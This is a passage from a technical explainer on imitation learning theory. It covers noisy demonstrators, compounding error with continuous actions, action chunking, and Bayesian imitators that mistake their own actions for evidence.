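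For deterministic demonstrators, a variant called NAILGUN works without advance knowledge of the noise, and its bound does not depend on H. However, the noise must be spread over several actions. If no action receives more than a share ρ of the noise, the demonstrator gives the right action with probability at least 1−η and any particular wrong action with probability at most ηρ. The larger the gap between these probabilities, the fewer runs NAILGUN needs.

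The table compares the bounds for 1,000 steps, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, with δ = 0.05 for the offline bound. It omits constants that the theorems do not specify, so only the rough sizes are meaningful. The offline and NAILGUN columns apply to deterministic demonstrators.

| Noise per step | Offline recordings | NAIL runs | NAILGUN runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 460 | 1.4 billion | 138 |
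| 1% | 4 million | 1.4 billion | 141 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^24 | 1.5 billion | 155 |

An exponential bound can be smaller than a polynomial one. At 1% noise, NAIL's general guarantee requires hundreds of times more runs than the exponential offline bound, which becomes the larger of the two only with more noise or longer runs. The H² in NAIL's bound may be pessimistic, since the researchers' lower bound for interactive methods grows only linearly with H.

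Experiments on language models tested the approach using on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model suggests or scores tokens along the way. The experiments compared cloning with two standard versions of this method and two based on NAIL. The student always writes its most likely token in the NAIL versions, but samples from its distribution in the standard ones.

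The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and write out every running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. Only about 0.3% of its recordings were therefore correct throughout. Both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and the standard versions failed even after 3 million examples. Without noise, cloning learned fastest. The design favours NAIL, however, because the teacher also answers at random after any mistake by the student, and a student that samples its tokens makes more mistakes.

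The second task used GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. To create noise, the researchers raised the teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which made unlikely tokens much more common and reduced the teacher's accuracy from 60% to 0%.

The student's accuracy was 9% before training. With the clean teacher, all the interactive methods did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. The researchers note that misspecification probably contributed to this gap, as the student was much smaller than the teacher. With the noisy teacher, cloning and the standard versions failed. The paper's appendix reports that both NAIL versions rose above the initial 9%, but the main text reports this for only one. Either way, a teacher that never solved a problem could still improve a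 student, because it only had to comment on one token at a time in text the student wrote.

### When many answers are correct

Matching the demonstrator's distribution may be the wrong goal when a question has many correct answers. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that a mathematical problem can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method and wording, while the user needs only one. They treat a whole answer as a single action. They assume that the true marking rule, which specifies the correct answers to each question, belongs to a limited set, but they do not assume this of the demonstrator's policy.

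In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner needs no data to answer correctly. But if there are infinitely many questions and the demonstrator favours a particular answer to each, no number of demonstrations is enough to match the demonstrator's distribution.

Maximum likelihood, the method behind cloning with log loss, can also produce a policy that scores badly. Suppose there is one question and two possible marking rules. The true rule accepts 101 answers, the other accepts 100, and the demonstrator always gives the only answer that both accept. If each candidate policy chooses uniformly among the answers one rule accepts, the demonstrated answer has probability 1/101 under the true rule's policy and 1/100 under the other. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the wrong policy, whose answers are wrong 99% of the time, however many demonstrations there are.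 Adding a candidate that always repeats the demonstrated answer would avoid this failure. But Joshi and colleagues show that if the candidates include every policy that gives only correct answers under some rule, maximum likelihood may learn nothing about questions it has not seen.

Their own method starts by giving each marking rule a weight of 1. For each question, it gives the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight, and then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator. It discards every rule that rejects the demonstrator's answer and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts that answer but rejects the learner's.

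If the demonstrator is always correct, this method makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N rules, even over an endless series of questions, and even though the learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong. For a million rules, the limit is 19 mistakes. The total weight never rises because the learner chooses the answer with the most support, so it discards at least as much weight as it adds. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total of N.

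Given m demonstrations on independently drawn questions, a version of this method achieves an error rate of order 1/m if the demonstrator is always correct. Otherwise, its shortfall is at most of order 1/√m. Neither rate depends on the length of the answers or on how many correct answers a question has.

The method may be hard to carry out because it has to search all possible answers and keep a weight for every rule. If the rules are neural networks, there are far too many to list. The guarantee also covers only what the rules mark. If they mark only correctness, the learner could give correct answers that are rude or reveal private information, even if the demonstrator never did. A small total variation distance from the demonstrator would also limit the probability of those outcomes.

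## Continuous actions, where total variation stops being informative

Steering angles, motor torques and robot arm positions are continuous actions, which can take any value in a range. Suppose the driver's steering angle is an exact function of the van's situation, and the van's program always steers 0.001 radians further to the left. A passenger would not notice the difference, but the event "the angle is exactly the driver's" has probability 1 under the driver's policy and 0 under the program's. The per-step gap in total variation (TV) is therefore 1, its maximum. The squared Hellinger distance is 2 and the KL divergence is infinite. All three values would be the same if the angles differed by a millionth of a radian.

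In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider a deterministic demonstrator whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number. From n exact examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action, but in the worst case it has probability 0 of matching the action exactly, however large n is. The log-loss guarantee and the coupling bound are therefore both vacuous, as the log-loss guarantee was for Walker2d.

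### When small differences stay small

The harm from a small steering error depends on how the system responds to it. Let e be the distance between the van and the place where the driver would have been. Suppose each step multiplies this distance by λ and adds a new error of 0.001:

e′ = λe + 0.001.

If λ = 0.5, old errors shrink and e stays below 0.002. If λ = 1, errors add up and e reaches 0.1 after 100 steps. If λ = 2, old errors double at each step and e passes 1 at step 10. In all three cases, the total variation distance between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions is 1.

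A more useful measure accounts for how far apart two actions are. For deterministic policies, it can be the distance between their actions. For random policies, it can be the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between the two policies' actions over all couplings. TV is the Wasserstein distance when any two different actions are at distance 1. In the steering example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. Guarantees based on the distance between actions require the reward to change gradually with the state and action, so they do not directly cover a reward that drops suddenly when a wheel leaves the road.

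They also require some form of stability. As Simchowitz and colleagues define it, changing one action by d changes the state k steps later by at most C × ρ^k × d, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. An error of 0.001 in every action then moves the state by at most 0.001 × C/(1−ρ). A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions follow a fixed sequence, and closed-loop stable if it holds while a policy reacts to the state. A ball in a bowl is open-loop stable, while a broom balanced on a palm is only closed-loop stable because someone has to keep correcting it.

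If the system is stable under the imitator's control, errors do not compound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that regret is at most C(2+L)/(1−ρ) times the training error, where L measures how strongly the imitator reacts to a change of state. The training error is the distance between the two policies' actions, summed over the steps and averaged over the demonstrator's runs. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 at any horizon. But a learner that does not know how the system responds cannot check whether its policy keeps the system stable.

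### An exponential lower bound

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong even under favourable conditions:

| | Conditions |
|---|---|
| System | deterministic and smooth; stable both open-loop and under the demonstrator's control; unknown to the learner |
| Demonstrator | deterministic and smooth; reacts only to the current state |
| Imitator | reacts only to the current state; its average action varies smoothly; any noise has the same distribution in every state |
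| Data | recordings of the demonstrator only |

Let ε_n be a training error that cloning can achieve with n demonstrations, and let an imitator's execution error be its extra expected cost compared with the demonstrator. In some problems that meet all these conditions, every such imitator can have an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05^H × ε_n. The growth stops at a threshold that depends on how smooth the imitator is. For H = 100, the factor 1.05^H is about 131, and if ε_n shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting it takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

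The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Setting a free parameter in the paper's construction to 0.4 gives the following pair, where x is the van's sideways drift, y is a second part of the state, and u and v are the controls.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
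| Demonstrator's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Demonstrator's v | 0.6x | 0 |

In both systems the demonstrator brings x to zero in one step, and y shrinks to a fifth of its value. If a recording starts with x = 0, x stays at 0 and the learner sees only u = −0.6y and v = 0, so it has to guess how to react when x drifts from 0. Suppose it chooses u = ax − 0.6y. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system A and by a − 0.9 in system B. The drift shrinks in A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the drift 15% larger per step in both systems, so a drift of 0.001 passes 1 after 50 steps.

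With no control, both systems would settle down. In system A, drift makes y negative, which pushes x back towards zero. Copying the demonstrator's −0.6y cancels that push. An imitator that applied no control would be safe, but it would not match the recordings.

The first small drift comes from a separate region where half the runs start. The demonstrator's action there follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate, so the imitator leaves the region slightly off course. The theorem restricts the imitator's policy and not the training method, so it also covers learners that know or infer the reward, as long as they do not interact with the system.

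Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system. As they trained policies with ordinary cloning, error on held-out demonstrations fell while execution error rose. Purely random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors did not build up.

### Which imitators escape

An imitator can avoid the exponential growth in this construction by violating any one of the conditions the theorem places on imitators. To see how in a simpler system, suppose the next x is either 2x + u or −2x + u, and the learner does not know which. A smooth policy is close to u = kx near zero, and for any k it at least doubles a small drift in one of the two cases.

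An imitator that can use the time step can alternate between u = −2x and u = 2x. One of these cancels the drift exactly, and x grows at most fourfold before that happens. An imitator with memory can work out the sign from one step and apply the right correction. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current x can also succeed by switching between the two corrections across ever narrower bands around zero, but such a policy is not smooth.

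Tossing a coin at each step to choose between the corrections works too. The policy's average action is then always zero, which is smooth, but the size of its noise depends on x. Each toss has an even chance of removing the drift for good and otherwise quadruples it. If any drift above 1 is counted as 1, the expected drift never exceeds roughly the square root of its starting value, so a starting drift of 0.0001 gives an expected drift of at most about 0.01. This kind of randomness does not remove the problem completely. For a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, the researchers prove a lower bound on a root-mean-square version of the error. The bound grows exponentially up to a threshold that shrinks more slowly than ε_n.

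For systems that need not be open-loop stable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 2^H × ε_n, capped at a constant, for every learner that has only the demonstrator's recordings. The bound holds even for learners that use memory, randomness or abrupt switching. The proof requires a state with at least 8·ln(2H) dimensions, or 43 for a run of 100 steps.

### Acting in chunks

Many robots predict a chunk of several actions from one observation and execute the whole chunk before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that this removes the exponential growth in error if the system is open-loop stable. In such a system, errors shrink while a fixed sequence of actions runs, but the imitator can amplify them if it responds to each new state.

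As a rough illustration, suppose errors shrink by 10% per step within a chunk, and each new look can multiply them by 5. Looking at every step could then make an error 4.5 times larger per step. After 16 steps without looking, the error shrinks to 0.185 of its original size, and a fivefold increase brings it back only to 0.93. If each look could multiply errors by 50, chunks of 38 steps would be enough to keep errors from growing. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification.

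With long enough chunks, the squared distance from the demonstrator's run, capped at 1 per step and summed over all steps, is at most a constant times the squared training error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The proof assumes that each chunk matches the actions some policy would take in some model of the system that the policy stabilizes. The model need not resemble the real system, but ordinary training does not guarantee that such a policy and model exist.

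The paper's experiments fit the theory. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer action chunks greatly improved success, even though the demonstrator was deterministic and the imitator saw the full state. Predicting longer chunks without executing more of each one had much less effect. The arm followed position commands through a low-level controller, which makes the system open-loop stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacked such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

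### Whether compounding error explains chunking in practice

Two robotics studies from August 2026 tested why chunks help. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point to the demonstrator's memory as a reason. A person may pause for a second before gripping an object, but an imitator that sees only the last two camera frames cannot tell how long it has been waiting. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may wait forever. A long chunk can get it past the pause.

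The researchers trained imitators that saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. On four simulated tasks, imitators trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out an intermediate number of actions at a time. When the demonstrations came from a program or trained policy that used only information available to the imitator, carrying out one action at a time was best. For one task, attaching a table leg, the researchers then added hidden pauses and repeated movements to the program, which made it useful again to carry out more actions at a time.

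Zeng and colleagues then used the table-leg task to measure the role of compounding error. If compounding error were the main reason for chunking, more data should favor shorter chunks. With 100 demonstrations from the program without memory, the best chunk length was 4 actions. With 200 it was 1, and increasing to 1,000 shifted the results only slightly further towards short chunks. Three rounds of human-guided corrections, each adding 40 demonstrations, also had little effect on the best length. Compounding error therefore had a clear effect only when data were scarce, although this part of the study covered a single task.

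A longer memory reduced the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden pauses, imitators that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than 4 actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame imitator used chunks of 6 actions and reached 90.6%. On two real-robot tasks, the best success rate rose from 75% to 90% for tipping a single pill out of a bottle, and from 80% to 85% for sliding paper into a small bag. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the gains could be due to chance.

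The tool-hanging experiment seems to conflict with these findings, because its demonstrator had no memory either. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it used too few demonstrations. They also note that its demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only successful runs can make the recorded behaviour depend on the past.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, delayed policies matched or beat chunking. The human's next action was easiest to predict from the observation 10 steps earlier. The researchers conclude that acting on old observations reduces compounding error, but that carrying out an unbroken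 sequence of actions is often unnecessary. Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task, so their result is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' result.

In other settings, delay did not fully explain chunking's advantage. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to learning many time lags at once, since a policy that predicts 20 actions acts like 20 delayed policies combined. Choosing among such delayed policies at random at each step matched chunking in all their simulated and real tasks.

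### Recording how the demonstrator recovers

Chunking fails when the system is unstable without control, so the data have to change. The action-chunking paper also studies a simple method that applies random disturbances while the demonstrator acts and records the intended action, not the disturbed one. In the pair of systems above, a sideways push of 0.1 would reveal the difference at once, since the demonstrator responds to the drift with −0.14 in system A and +0.09 in system B.

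Suppose half the recordings are clean and half contain disturbances of size σ. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, the squared execution error is at most a constant times H/σ² times the squared training error. For H = 100, H/σ² is 10,000 when σ = 0.1 and 400 when σ = 0.5, so larger disturbances give a better guarantee as long as the system still behaves smoothly. Unlike DAgger, this method collects all the data before training and doesn't need the demonstrator to label states the learner visits.

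The undisturbed half of the recordings is necessary because disturbances shift the demonstrator's average path. With only disturbed recordings, an error of order σ⁴ can remain however small the training error is. Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved that cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator's own states are spread out in every direction. Random disturbances don't have to reach every direction, because they push the state most strongly in the directions where action errors would grow fastest and the demonstrator's corrections matter most.

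On HalfCheetah, disturbances with σ between 0.5 and 1 made cloning about as good as DAgger. At σ = 1, each control was off by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the imitator's performance. Disturbances of that size would be dangerous on a public road, and the researchers acknowledge that they may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

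Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, extract more information from ordinary recordings by training the imitator to match both the demonstrator's actions and how fast those actions change. They prove a tighter error bound and report better results in simulated control tasks. But the rates of change show only how the demonstrator reacts along its own path. The recordings in systems A and B contain no sideways drift, so this training would not show which correction is right.

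### Making total variation informative again

Noise can also restore TV as a useful measure. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, added random noise to the states the imitator sees, both in training and in use. Suppose two states are 0.001 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The TV distance between the two noisy observations is then 0.04, so a coupling can make the imitator act identically in both states with probability 0.96. If the van has strayed slightly, the imitator will usually choose the same action as if the van were still on the driver's path. Low-level controllers, which hold the van near a requested position, then bring it back.

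With such controllers, the probability that the two runs differ by more than ε is at most of order Hε + S/ε², where S is the total Wasserstein distance between the two policies' actions along the demonstrator's runs. This bound is small only if S is very small. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 0.1, and S must be at most 10⁻⁷ for the second to be no larger, ignoring constants. In practice the method needed little data. On a simulated drone, one demonstration with controllers and noise gave better results than ten without either.

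When the demonstrator is deterministic, adding noise only to the actions does not give a useful bound over long runs. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that, in a stable system, regret is at most of order H times the training error if the imitator's action distribution changes gradually in TV as the state changes. But the constant in this bound grows as the noise shrinks. Halving the noise roughly halves its contribution to the training error and doubles the constant, so reducing the noise does not make the bound informative.

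The same paper analyses quantisation, the division of actions into bins that makes log-loss learning possible again. The imitator picks a bin and carries out its representative action. If no action is more than ε_q from its representative, the demonstrator acts at random, and the system is stable, then regret is at most of order

H × √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + H² × ε_q.

This result assumes that every candidate's action distribution changes gradually in TV. The second term does not shrink with more data. Rounding moves the state by an amount of order ε_q, so each step has a probability of order ε_q of producing a different action. The factor H² then arises as in the older εT² bound. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05, H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, the two terms are about 4 and 10 out of a possible 100, ignoring constants. With ε_q = 0.01, the second term alone is 100, so the bound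 is useless.

A deterministic demonstrator's quantised actions jump at bin edges, but in nearby states they differ by at most a few bin widths, which is enough for a similar guarantee. The H² term disappears if small deviations cannot reinforce themselves, which roughly means that a small change in action changes the state so little that the demonstrator's response is smaller than the original change.

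Some robots round actions with a quantiser that a neural network learned from the recordings. Its average rounding error on the recordings may be tiny, but its representative actions in nearby states may be far apart. The paper constructs a stable system where even the demonstrator's own policy loses a constant share of the total reward after such rounding. Uniform bins avoid this because they limit the rounding error for every action, including those not in the recordings.

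A learned model of the system can reduce the loss due to quantisation from H²ε_q to Hε_q. The imitator observes the real starting state, simulates the whole run in the model, and then carries out the simulated actions as one long chunk, without observing the real state again. In the example, the loss falls from 10 to 0.1, but the learner also needs enough data to learn the model. The paper also proves that a loss of order Hε_q is unavoidable for any offline learner that fits each step using only the data up to that step.

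## Posterior beliefs about the demonstrator

Unlike cloning, which selects one policy, a Bayesian learner keeps every candidate policy, gives each a weight and predicts the demonstrator's next action with the weighted average. This yields an error bound for a single endless run, even if the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the entire history. However, the bound applies to a learner that watches the demonstrator, and it can fail once the learner starts to act.

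### From prior weights to predictions

Cohen and colleagues use the example of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and decision, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve probabilities give 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the agent.

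Before seeing any data, the learner gives each model a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each action by the demonstrator, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. These new weights are the posterior weights, and the posterior mixture is the average of the models' predictions under them. The table follows one client's star decision, starting from equal weights.

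| Agent's decisions so far | Weight of 1/3 | Weight of 2/3 | Weight of 1 | Mixture's probability of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| yes | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| yes, no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

### A lifetime limit on error

Under realizability, one of the models matches the demonstrator. Let w be that model's prior weight. The mixture's probability for a sequence of actions is the weighted sum of the probabilities under all the models. The true model alone contributes w times the true probability, so the mixture's probability is at least that large. The true probability divided by the mixture's is therefore at most 1/w, and the logarithm of this ratio is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence.

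Averaged over the demonstrator's runs, this log ratio is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole runs. It is also the sum of the expected per-step divergences, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So if KL_t is the divergence at step t,

E[KL₁] + E[KL₂] + E[KL₃] + … ≤ ln(1/w).

Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives this proof of a result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected sum of the squared per-step TV gaps is at most half the KL bound. For the travel agent with equal prior weights, the bounds over infinitely many steps are about 13.2 for KL and 6.6 for squared TV. The expected number of steps with a gap above 0.1 is therefore at most 659. A list a million times longer would raise the KL bound only to 27.

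The bound allows errors to occur at any time. If the third client first writes after two years, the learner only then begins to learn that client's tastes. The sum of the unsquared gaps can also be infinite. Over 1,000 steps they could add up to 81, an average of only 0.08 per step, but the coupling bound on the trajectory gap would then be useless.

An unlucky run can have a much larger total error than the average. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, prove that with probability at least 1−δ the total KL is at most

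e × ln(6/δ) × (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

For the travel agent and δ = 0.001, this is about 490, while Markov's inequality alone would give 13,183. To see how bad luck raises the total, suppose a driver tosses a fair coin at each crossroads, and the only rival model is of a driver who always turns right. The coin-tossing driver turns right ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024. The odds then favour the rival model by 1,024 to 1, and the mixture gives a left turn a probability of about 1/2,050 instead of 1/2.

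The learner cannot calculate its own error because it does not know which model is true, but Lattimore and colleagues give an estimate it can calculate. With equal prior weights, the learner keeps every model whose probability for the actions so far has never fallen below δ times the mixture's. The estimate is the largest squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's prediction and any kept model's prediction. With probability at least 1−δ, the estimate is never below the true error. The expected sum of the estimates is also finite, but its bound is far higher, about 31 million for the travel agent with δ = 0.05. A cautious imitator can ask for help when plausible models disagree in this way.

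### Why a single best guess does worse

Following only the model with the largest posterior weight often takes less computation. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that the total expected squared error is then at most 21/w. This bound is exponentially larger than ln(1/w), and they show that it cannot be improved in general, except for the constant.

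Suppose the driver always turns right, and the learner starts with N equally weighted models. One correctly predicts a right turn on every trip. The others switch permanently from right to left, the first on trip 1, the second on trip 2, and so on. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the model that switches soonest, it wrongly predicts a left turn on the first trip and drops that model. It repeats this on each trip until only the correct model remains. With N = 531,441, it makes 531,440 mistakes.

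The mixture gives a left turn probability 1/N on the first trip, because only one model predicts it. This probability rises as the learner eliminates models, but the expected number of mistakes over all trips is only 12.8. The total KL in this example is exactly ln N, so the lifetime bound cannot be improved either.

*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) explains the difference between predicting with the single best model and predicting by weighted majority vote when every model predicts with certainty. A wrong prediction from the single best model may eliminate only one model, whereas a wrong majority vote eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. With 531,441 equally weighted models, the vote can be wrong at most 19 times.

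A learner that commits to a single guess can also rule out something the demonstrator does. Suppose the two models are a driver who tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right and a driver who always turns left. They have equal prior weights, and the demonstrator is the coin-tosser. After one left turn, the always-left model is twice as probable as the other. A learner that follows it gives a right turn probability 0, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The posterior mixture gives a right turn probability 1/6.

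The 1/w error is not always serious in practice. Poland and Hutter describe a set of biased coins for which the total error is of order 1/w. The error at each step shrinks steadily, and the total is large only because tiny errors continue for an enormous number of steps.

Cloning with log loss also follows one model, but its bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. It learns from independent recordings of whole runs, and each new recording has the same chance of showing that a wrong candidate is wrong. In the single endless run above, the rivals match the driver until they switch, so earlier data cannot show that they are wrong.

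### Merging over the whole future

The lifetime bound concerns the next action, but to limit the probability of an event such as "the van will crash one day", the learner needs a small TV distance over the entire remaining future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a condition for this in 1962. Let P be the demonstrator's distribution over infinite runs and Q the learner's. Suppose P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Then, as the history grows, the TV distance between P and Q over the entire remaining future, given that history, tends to 0 with probability 1 under P.

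Hutter notes that the Bayesian mixture meets this condition because it gives every event at least w times its true probability. The theorem doesn't require that mistakes be recoverable or that situations repeat, so it covers driving, where one careless second can have permanent effects. By contrast, if a van's probability of turning right stays at 0.6 while the driver's is 0.7, the two distributions never merge.

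Absolute continuity is close to necessary for merging. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a converse by Kalai and Lehrer, which says that merging implies absolute continuity if Q gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur under P. Absolute continuity can fail when a learner has a continuous range of models. Suppose the driver turns right with probability 0.7 and the learner's prior is uniform over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The learner's predictions of the next turn converge to the driver's, but it always gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run share of right turns is exactly 0.7. That event has probability 1 under the driver's policy, so the TV distance over the infinite future stays at 1. The lifetime KL is infinite in such cases, although *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* notes that the cumulative KL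 grows only logarithmically with time.

The merging theorem also gives no rate. For forecasts of the next h actions, the lifetime bound grows by a factor of h, because each step falls within h overlapping forecasts. For forecasts of the infinite future, there is no bound. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two models, one that always turns right and one that turns right for a million trips and then left. If the driver always turns right, the mixture predicts the first million turns perfectly. But throughout those trips it gives probability one half to a left turn at some point, so the TV distance over the infinite future is 0.5.

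### When the imitator produces the history

All these guarantees hold on histories that the demonstrator produces. Hutter's paper on loss bounds explicitly assumes that the learner's actions do not affect the environment, which is reasonable for forecasting the weather but not for driving a van.

Suppose an imitator takes over from the travel agent on the first day. It draws each decision from the mixture and updates its weights on its own decisions as if the agent had made them. Its runs then have exactly the mixture's distribution, because the probabilities of the successive decisions multiply. The imitator therefore behaves as if it had drawn one model at random from the prior and followed it forever, and it picks the right model with probability 1/531,441. Its posterior may still put nearly all its weight on one model, but that will be whichever model its own early choices happened to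 favour. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by updating the weights only on the demonstrator's actions.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of error self-delusion. They show that it can occur even when the learner has a perfect model of the demonstrator, if the demonstrator knows something the learner does not.

For example, suppose that each day one of two bridges, north or south, is clear and the other is congested. A dispatcher tells the driver, but not the van, which one is clear. The driver takes the clear bridge on 90% of crossings. A crossing is smooth with probability 0.75 on the clear bridge and 0.25 on the congested one. The van is given these probabilities and starts with even odds on which bridge is clear. It picks north at random and is delayed.

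| | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "north is clear" | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Score for "south is clear" | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Probability that north is clear | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of taking north next | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The first column would be right if the driver had taken north, because the driver's choice reflects the dispatcher's message. The van chose at random, so its choice carries no information about the message. By counting that choice as evidence, the van becomes more confident in north after a delay there.

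The error can reinforce itself. Suppose the south bridge is clear but the van is nearly certain that the north one is. At each crossing, the van's own choice adds an average of 1.76 to the log odds for north, while the outcome subtracts only 0.55. On more than a third of days, the van settles permanently on the congested bridge. In this example, the van can get stuck this way whenever the driver's choices indicate the clear bridge more reliably than the crossing outcomes do, so a more careful driver makes the van more likely to get stuck.

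The remedy is to treat the van's own actions as interventions by leaving their probabilities out of Bayes' rule. The van still learns from the effects of its actions. It can then sample a bridge from the corrected posterior and act as the driver would if that bridge were clear. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration with using what the learner already knows.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate both methods with a five-armed slot machine. The demonstrator knows the best arm and plays it 60% of the time. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator treated its own choices as evidence, it mostly repeated a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms and came to favour the best one in all three.

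The same issue arises in language models, because their earlier answers become part of the text from which they predict the next token. Ortega and colleagues imagine a conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected the order to tacos. The effect should be small when the user's messages make the missing information clear.

Ortega and colleagues propose training a network to handle its own actions correctly by letting it act and then asking the demonstrator for the ideal action at that point. The network's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. This resembles DAgger, but here the demonstrator's answers are necessary even if the network is arbitrarily expressive and the recordings contain every possible sequence.

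Recordings alone are generally not enough, because the learner cannot tell what would have followed a different action. If the recorded driver took south and the van tries north, the rest of that recording no longer applies. A recording that begins with north may come from a day when the other bridge was clear. Learning from them therefore requires assumptions about the hidden information, and Ortega and colleagues leave open how to build these into training.

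### Demonstrators with a hidden context

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when an imitator can eventually make up for missing information. In its setting, a context, such as which bridge is clear, stays fixed throughout each run. The demonstrator knows the context, but the imitator sees only the history.

No imitator can match the demonstrator on the first crossing, so ordinary realizability fails. Swamy and colleagues replace it with asymptotic realizability, which requires that the history eventually reveals enough about the context and that some history-based policy in the learner's set has errors in matching the demonstrator that tend to zero. They compare long-run average reward per step, which ignores any finite period of poor performance at the start. The table gives their bounds, without constants, on how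 far the imitator's average can fall below the demonstrator's.

| Learner | Training data | Limit on the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, such as DAgger | own runs, with the demonstrator's answers | long-run error × cost of recovering from a mistake |
| Reward-matching, such as GAIL | own runs, compared with recordings | long-run error |
| Offline, such as cloning | recordings only | sum of the errors at all steps |

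If the long-run error is zero and the loss from mistakes is bounded, the first two limits are also zero. The offline limit still includes every early error, and the sum of the errors can be infinite even if they converge to zero.

Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to show that the offline limit can reflect a real loss. At step t, the learner steps off with probability 1/(t+1), after which it earns nothing. Its error tends to zero, but its chance of surviving t steps is also 1/(t+1), so it almost surely falls eventually and loses all of the average reward. Their formula for this loss grows without limit because it counts falls by learners that have already fallen, but the correct calculation leads to the same conclusion. The example has no hidden context, and the interactive guarantee would fail here too, since nobody can recover from the fall. The advantage of training on one's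 own runs therefore depends on being able to recover from mistakes.

Swamy and colleagues tested the effect of self-delusion using a five-armed machine that gave noisy signals about whether the imitator had picked the right arm. They compared two imitators that knew the exact probabilities and used Bayes' rule, so neither lacked data. One treated its own choices as evidence, as an offline learner implicitly does, and the other treated them as interventions. After 2,000 steps, the imitator that treated its choices as interventions matched the demonstrator at every noise level except the one at which the signals carried no information. The other imitator succeeded at some noise levels and failed at others, with sharp boundaries between them. Where it failed, it kept repeating its first choice, which was right one time in five. It succeeded over a wider range of signal noise when the demonstrator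 made more mistakes, as the bridge example suggests.

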